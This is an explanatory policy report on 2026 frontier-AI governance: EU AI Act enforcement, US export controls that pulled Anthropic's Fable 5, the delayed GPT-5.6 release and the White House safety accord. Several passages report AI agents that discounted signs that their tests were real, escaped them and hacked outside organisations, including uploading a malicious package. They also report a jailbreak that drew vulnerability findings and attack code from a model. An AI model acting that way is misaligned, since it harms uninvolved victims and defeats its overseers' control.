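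In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which summarises that report, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is a small but clear case of compulsory powers adding to voluntary cooperation, because the companies could no longer decide how much to provide.

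In November, the Commission asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). By December 6, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, ordered either company to change anything, or fined anyone under the Act's rules for models.

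### Does the Act cover testing before release?

The incidents happened during tests, and the Act may not apply to all testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that a separate article excludes such work from the Act altogether. Constantin reports that lawyers think these exclusions put the tests outside the AI Office's authority.

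Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to argue that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this argument some support. Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use, and a developer can hardly assess the risks of development if it ignores its own internal research. The Act also treats some internal uses as equivalent to release. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company that builds a model into its own systems can't rely on the exception for purely internal processes if the model carries systemic risk.

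Neither argument clearly covers an experimental model that a company is only testing. The lawyers' reading is more natural in that case, because the duties in Article 55 apply to general-purpose models and the definition excludes experimental models that are only being tested. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company was testing a model it already offered in Europe. The Next Web reported in July that one of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face breach was Sol, then the company's flagship. The outcome may therefore depend on which version OpenAI was testing and whether customers in the EU could use it.

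Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That position will be hard to defend if the EU's courts accept the lawyers' reading. The Act would then regulate a model's release but not a stage at which models have already broken into other organisations' systems, and the EU would have to amend it to cover that stage.

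### Objections and delays

The industry complains mainly about cost, arguing that the Act forces companies to spend money on lawyers that they would rather spend on engineers. However, only a few developers have the heaviest duties, and they already test their models and publish safety frameworks. Their added cost comes mostly from documenting that work and answering officials. Smaller companies that train general-purpose models have fewer duties, but they also have fewer staff to handle them.

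Delay is a related worry. Bertuzzi expects that some advanced models may reach Europe a few weeks later than other markets while companies finish their compliance work, and suggests the wait might be worthwhile if Europeans can trust what they use. A few weeks is a short wait for a useful safety check, but it is harder to justify if officials don't have the staff to examine what the companies send them.

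Supporters of the Act share that concern about staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, referred to the AI Office's "lack of capacities" and hoped it would not waste energy on niche concerns. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, states that the Commission should give the office adequate money and enough permanent experts, but leaves the amounts to the normal budget process. In November, researchers and civil society groups, including the 2015 letter's co-author Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

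The office has limited staff, so it also has to choose which risks to pursue. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Euronews that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should not focus only on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights. American pressure may also affect these choices. Most developers with the heaviest obligations are American, and President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the fine against Google.

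The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Terms such as "systemic risk" and "adequate" protection leave a lot to judgment. The Commission published its report on responsibility for risk 15 months after the code, partly because companies needed clearer guidance on that commitment. More exact rules would be easier to follow but would go out of date faster. The Act therefore keeps general duties in the statute and leaves the detail to a code, which officials can revise without new legislation.

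In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause major parts of the Act for two years. The EU eventually postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not the duties for models. The new date for most of these uses is December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The Hellenic Copyright Organization says some of the postponed rules will not apply until 2028.

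Delays in the EU's own preparations were part of the reason. According to the amending law, the technical standards companies needed for high-risk systems were late, as were the national bodies that would check compliance. The code for models was also late, but it appeared three weeks before the duties it explained took effect, so the Commission could keep the original date for them.

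## Federal control in the United States without a statute

The AI Act allows the European Commission to inspect a model or restrict its sale. No federal statute gives American officials similar power over frontier models, but in 2026 the Trump administration used voluntary testing, export law and informal requests to delay one leading model and force two others off the market.

### Testing before release

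The voluntary testing began under President Biden with the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* dates the agreements to May 5, 2026, and adds that the three developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can use these models to see what a criminal could do after defeating a model's filters or stealing its weights.

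The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. Both institutes have published some results, but the public has no right to see the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

Neither institute can stop a release, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. A developer that shows CAISI a model is therefore showing it to a department that has other ways to restrict the model.

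### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began work on a more formal review. The plan divided the president's supporters, and some opponents feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed a version that cut the government's period of access from 90 days to 30.

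The signed order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to set up a review with three parts by August 1:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive government systems, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
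2. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet it.

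The order cites the president's general authority but no particular statute. It expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create one lawfully. The order also gives developers no rights enforceable in court. The Congressional Research Service points out that the review could miss dangers if major developers stayed out, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review period was too short.

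### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

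The concern came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. They had found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He thought the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

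Anthropic later published tests supporting its view. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep the technique from attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has not published its own evidence. Within about two weeks, Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused more harmless coding requests. The fact that the flaw could be fixed doesn't show that it justified a ban.

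The legal basis was a type of letter that immediately requires one company to get a licence to export something. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

It is doubtful that the law reaches that far. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule clearly covers model weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights and only send prompts and get answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the department said that potential access to a technology does not by itself "release" it. The department also traditionally treated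 cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

The government could reply in two ways. It could argue that access might amount to a gradual release of the technology, because foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack tool. This second theory would more naturally justify blocking dangerous answers than banning every foreign user. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter applied to foreigners from every country, although the rule it cited covers military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China.

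A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in court on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a judge may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

The government lifted the export controls in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because its few users were easier to vet. Lutnick's letter of June 30, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a fragile truce.

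As the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. No law required these promises, but the company made them after a ban on its newest products. Its earlier cooperation had not protected it from the ban. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, notes that both the US and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release.

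### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI agreed. The next day it opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this kind of government process permanent because it kept useful tools from developers, cyber defenders and others. OpenAI had concluded that Sol, the most capable version, did not reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in its safety framework, so the government was asking for more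 caution than OpenAI thought the framework required.

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Altman said the company had made many changes during the talks but did not specify them, according to Fortune (2026).

The White House cited no legal power for the request because, in its view, it needed none. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the outcome as a "green light", an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

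### Why critics call it licensing

The administration has not published the voluntary framework that it says it completed on August 1. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued on September 1 to obtain the framework's contents, the names of participating companies and the government's legal reasoning. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says the framework covers certain models whose developers do not release their code to the public. If it covers only those, it leaves out openly published models, which are the hardest to withdraw. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (The Information, November 2026).

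In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner is a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, which had published his full argument in August as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single measure creates a licence, but argues that together the measures let the government decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, so it had good reason to think that refusing would have serious consequences.

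Conner is a political opponent of the administration, but some people on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation is a technology think tank with conservative ties. Its post *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that June's events proved its author's warning correct. The warning, made when the order was signed, was that the order really created involuntary preapproval.

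The comparison with licensing is inexact because OpenAI could legally have launched GPT-5.6 without permission. Axios's source also said that OpenAI began working with officials on the release before the action against Anthropic, so fear was probably not its only motive. Even so, the description fits June and July well. The August framework is harder to judge, because outsiders don't know what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

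### The cryptography request

In December the government reportedly tried to influence research as well as releases. OpenAI and Anthropic had told officials about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments. The NSA then asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's December 2026 summary of a New York Times report, "NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports".

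The companies replied on December 5 in their "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography". They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Nobody has publicly identified a legal power behind the NSA's request. The companies' reply is some evidence that they can resist an informal request, although they may have agreed to more in private. The NSA is also awkward to refuse because its director decides which models count as covered frontier models under the June order.

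The government can reasonably argue for keeping a serious weakness secret while engineers repair it. But the NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking codes, so it might benefit from secrecy that lasts longer than the repairs require. In the December 2026 essay "In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less", the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, since other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries.

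### Fast action without published rules

The great advantage of these methods is speed. The government acted against Fable three days after its release, and the models were offline within hours. Legislation is much slower. California took almost two years to bring a frontier AI law into force, and the European Commission waited about as long for its enforcement powers. If a newly released model could help criminals shut down a power grid, officials would need to act within hours. Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

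But developers cannot prepare for a standard they have not seen. The threshold for a covered model is classified, and the June letter did not explain how good Fable's safeguards had to be. Anthropic warned that if the government banned every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release anything. Tech Policy Press proposes that officials keep the detailed tests secret but publish a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether to expect a review.

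A developer also has little chance to appeal. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the court review that agency actions ordinarily receive, although judges can still hear claims that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. An informal request is even harder to challenge because, officially, the company has chosen to comply. Anthropic negotiated, and another company filed the lawsuit over Anthropic's models.

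The evidence is mixed on whether the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI equally. Anthropic received a legal order after launch, while OpenAI received a request before launch. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who suspects that the government mainly wanted to hurt a company it disliked. The critic may be right, but the restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were also worried about the technology. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 after its limited launch and went 19 days without Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic still fared worse, because it had to take a product away from existing customers.

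The reviews also have a large gap, because they focus on what outsiders could do with a released model rather than on accidents during a developer's own tests. OpenAI released Sol after weeks of government scrutiny, and the model was involved in the Hugging Face breach that same month.

Officials could act quickly without most of these defects. A statute could let them suspend a model at once, then require them to give reasons and defend the decision in court within days. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

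### Why Congress has not passed a general law

On September 29, 2026, one senator blocked a bill that would have made government review of frontier models mandatory. The bill's supporters had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a full debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. The objection does not show how a majority would have voted. Without unanimous consent, supporters need time on the Senate floor and usually 60 of the 100 votes.

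Other bills would give the federal government different kinds of power:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI supports it, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing.
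- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident.
- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. It would largely settle the legal question about Fable in the government's favour, without adding safety standards.

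Outside evaluation alone may not be enough. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators also need common measurement standards, a way to report failures, and rules that force companies to fix them.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash". Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said a clause overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

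Anthropic's draft would have protected the company from another letter like the one in June, but it also set a higher bar for government intervention than its chief executive, Amodei, had suggested days before that letter arrived. He had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed "unacceptable risks", a standard that could be met long before anyone could prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

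Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal duties should replace state laws, and the president's position makes a compromise harder. Trump's June order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" as a threat to American leadership in AI, and Rubio-Licht reports that the administration does not share the industry's view of the risks. Congress would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to pass a law. The administration has little reason to seek a law that would make it publish its standards and defend its decisions, since it has already restricted models without one.

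## The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. That summer, several developers had admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The companies promised internal controls, outside assessment and board oversight. In early December they agreed to the first deadlines.

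### The incidents of summer 2026

An AI agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Developers test how well their agents can hack and are supposed to run these tests in closed environments. That summer, agents repeatedly reached real systems whose owners had nothing to do with the tests.

The best-known case is the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. According to emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks.

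Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. In its September 2026 report "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", the company said it had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public site where programmers download software. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models recklessly carried on after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

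Meta confirmed its own incident in August, CNN reported in "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing". Google followed in September, according to The Indian Express's "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI". Four of the accord's six signatories had therefore admitted to at least one break-in. The victims included businesses and government agencies, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

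Most of these cases are public because the developers chose to disclose them. That counts in favour of voluntary disclosure, but it doesn't show how many incidents companies have kept to themselves. In November, California alleged in its complaint against OpenAI that the company had more than 80 losses of control during testing.

US officials met the leading developers at the White House on August 4, which led to a voluntary framework whose contents the administration kept private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On September 21, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, signed a declaration demanding compulsory tests and outside reviews for the most capable models, according to New Vision. The United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and France did not sign it.

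### Who wrote the accord

The accord began as an idea of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico. The plan came out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who sat next to Zuckerberg at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent a draft to the other executives before they met Trump for lunch on September 29. Huang gathered support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

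Meta was an unexpected author, because a year earlier it had refused to sign any part of the European Union's code of practice, complaining that the code went far beyond the law. The accord is much closer to what Meta had wanted, since it has fewer than 400 words and leaves the details to each company.

The document is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The second name is misleading because "superintelligence" ordinarily means AI far more capable than people, while Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). He ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day.

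### The four commitments

The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of protection that a company training and releasing frontier models should have:

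1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks the controls. It makes sure that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems it reveals.
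3. Outside assessment. An independent external auditor or evaluator judges whether the controls are working.
4. Board review. An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

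Banks and other large companies manage risk in a similar way. One group runs the controls, a second checks them, and auditors report to directors who do not manage the business. The arrangement is sensible because the people who build a model have strong incentives to believe that it is safe. But it is only as good as the underlying controls. If a company decides to monitor very little, the other three layers could confirm that it does this limited monitoring well.

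The first commitment fits the summer's incidents better than some existing laws do. It applies during training, whereas lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act covers experimental models before release, and California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. But the wording is less strict than it looks, because a company promises only controls that are meant to stop its models from hacking. If an agent escaped again, the company could say that its controls had failed without admitting that it had broken the accord.

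The four commitments do not include a promise to withhold a dangerous model or stop training it. The board committee must make sure the company fixes problems, but the company can decide whether to release the model in the meantime.

### Who signed and who did not

Six executives signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Huang, Elon Musk of xAI, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. More than 30 people sat at the table, according to New Vision.

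Some lists of signatories name SpaceX, others name xAI, and Tom's Hardware uses "SpaceXAI". All three names refer to the same signatory. xAI, which Musk founded, is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch. Both companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Microsoft trains its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so each has a financial interest in at least one signatory. Their failure to sign does not prove that they reject the accord's contents, but because companies could decline to sign, the accord cannot set a minimum standard for the industry.

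### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories gave their word in public and would look bad if they broke it, but the accord has no penalty and creates no new legal duty. Its last paragraph says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump promised the same day not to stifle the technology, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

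The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. He noted that the strongest tool in the document is an audit, which cannot stop an incident. But he also thought that companies could not simply ignore a public code while calls for regulation were growing. Those calls are probably the main pressure on signatories to comply, because a company that ignored the accord would give Congress a good argument for a law.

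Older laws could make some of the promises more binding than the accord does. Falsely telling customers that an independent auditor was in place could count as deception under consumer law. If a signatory wrote the audit into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, its moral duty to undergo the audit would become a legal duty.

The federal government has shown little interest in using consumer law this way. Asked about enforcement, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would catch people who misuse AI. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law.

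### The December deadlines

The September text contained no dates. Trump had said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that role now appears to belong to a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair. On December 3, after the task force met the six companies, the White House published a first timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five steps:

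| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

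These dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year's Day, reporters can ask each company for the name of its auditor and read its roadmap. The last item is weaker than the rest because it only commits a company to aim to hold a meeting, so the company can keep its promise even if the meeting never happens.

The most important steps still have no common date. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each company sets its own timeline for the controls. A signatory could therefore meet every deadline in the table without having any new controls in operation or any audit findings.

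The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need standards for it to apply. Starting early might help, because the auditor could point out gaps while the company is still writing its standards. But the auditor could also end up helping to design controls that it later has to judge.

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as "binding" but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which is more accurate until the government attaches a consequence. Many signatories of the Seoul commitments missed a deadline they had nine months to meet. The December timetable gives these companies four weeks for its first three steps, though several already have something similar in place.

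### Compared with the 2023 commitments

The accord covers much less ground than the White House commitments of 2023, but it goes further on how a company should supervise itself.

| 2023 promise | Closest commitment in the 2026 accord |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming by people inside and outside the company | Internal monitoring, and an outside assessment of whether the controls work |
| Sharing information about dangers with companies and governments | Regular meetings between the companies on standards and best practices |
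| Guarding unreleased model weights as carefully as the company's most valuable secrets | None specifically |
| Bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report flaws | None |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | None |
| A public report on every significant new model | None; findings go to a board committee |
| Research on societal risks such as bias | None |
| Using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer | None |
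| None | An internal team that checks the controls |
| None | Review by an independent committee of directors |

The commitments in the first row differ in what outsiders examine. Under the 2023 text, outsiders were to attack a model and see what it did, while under the accord an outsider assesses the company's controls. A thorough auditor would test the models as well, but a less thorough one could interview staff, read the procedures and conclude that the controls were adequate. The accord's list of dangers is also shorter. The 2023 companies agreed to look for models that could copy themselves or control physical systems, while the accord names only cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking as examples.

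The last two promises of 2023 were loosely worded, so dropping them is no great loss. The missing public reports matter more. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 signatories because those companies had promised to publish information, though they earned only about half the available points. Researchers would struggle to repeat the exercise in 2028 if most of the evidence stayed in board papers.

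The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in the version for the second group of signatories, says that companies' responsibilities depend on their part in developing AI. Under the 2026 accord, however, Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has the same four commitments as OpenAI. The 2023 signatories also expected regulation to replace their promises, while the 2026 signatories say only that a law may eventually make sense.

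For some signatories, the accord adds little. OpenAI already has a board committee on safety that can halt a release, and Anthropic already gives METR access to its reports. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies had already promised some of the steps or taken them in some form. The accord could change more at Meta and xAI, which both received a D in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index.

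In one respect the accord asks for more than California's SB 53, because all six signatories have agreed to hire an auditor.

### How independent is the auditor?

The accord does not define "independent". Avani Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune in November, that the text leaves open who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires, and how to deal with conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the third commitment with assessments of very different quality.

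Each company chooses and hires its own auditor, and presumably pays for the audit. The auditor reports to the board committee. The four commitments do not require the company to publish the report or send it to the government.

Desai describes how this could go wrong. A developer hires a firm and agrees on a narrow scope, and the firm writes a favourable report. Customers then take the report as approval of the whole system, although the auditor never looked at the most serious risks. The problem is worse if the same firm helped build the controls. A dispute over a finding is the hardest case, because the developer can press the auditor to soften its conclusions and can replace it the following year.

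Desai proposes that assessors disclose their commercial ties before they start, use fixed criteria, explain their methods and accept outside review of their own work. Desai also wants minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, formal accreditation. Technical evaluators know how models behave under attack, while professional auditors know how to examine evidence and internal controls, and neither group is necessarily qualified to do the other's job.

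Desai has a business interest in these proposals, which Fortune discloses above the article. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter qualifications would bring the firm customers and keep out some competitors. This is a reason for caution about the case for accreditation, which could favour established audit firms over small research groups such as METR. It does not weaken the observation that the accord leaves its key word undefined.

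Financial auditing shows that an audit can be credible even when the client pays for it. American listed companies also pay their own auditors, but directors from outside the management must hire the firm, federal rules limit what else it can sell to the client, a public body inspects its work, and investors can read its opinion. The accord has something like the first of these safeguards if the board committee hires the auditor, but it has none of the others. A planned industry-run authority might certify auditors, but the companies have to hire theirs by the end of December.

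"Independent" is just as vague when it describes the board committee. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace any director who opposes him. OpenAI's directors have stronger backing because of the conditions that the attorneys general set in 2025.

### Support and criticism

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord with reservations. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation for frontier AI, but says it leaves other questions about governing these systems unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, and said companies also need that freedom to make their models safer.

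Trump's own defence was that AI models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. Developers do know their models best. But the accord depends on outside assessors, and Trump's Commerce Department already tests frontier models, so the administration evidently thinks outsiders can learn something useful.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the lunch to Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference at which 44 countries planned the post-war financial system. The accord produced a page of text and a plan to meet again, whereas Bretton Woods produced the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which were backed by treaties, staff and money.

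The signatories were more modest about the accord. Zuckerberg and Amodei each called it a start, and Amodei said that the way to address AI's "very real risks" was "still under discussion". Musk said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Under the accord, an external auditor assesses the companies, though they intend to work out the standards together.

Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing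 just after the hacking incidents, and expected the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improve.

Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, went further. He wants legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers, which in his view drives them to make unsafe decisions that harm the public. The accord does nothing about that race, because each company keeps its own schedule and can release its next model while the audit is still under way.

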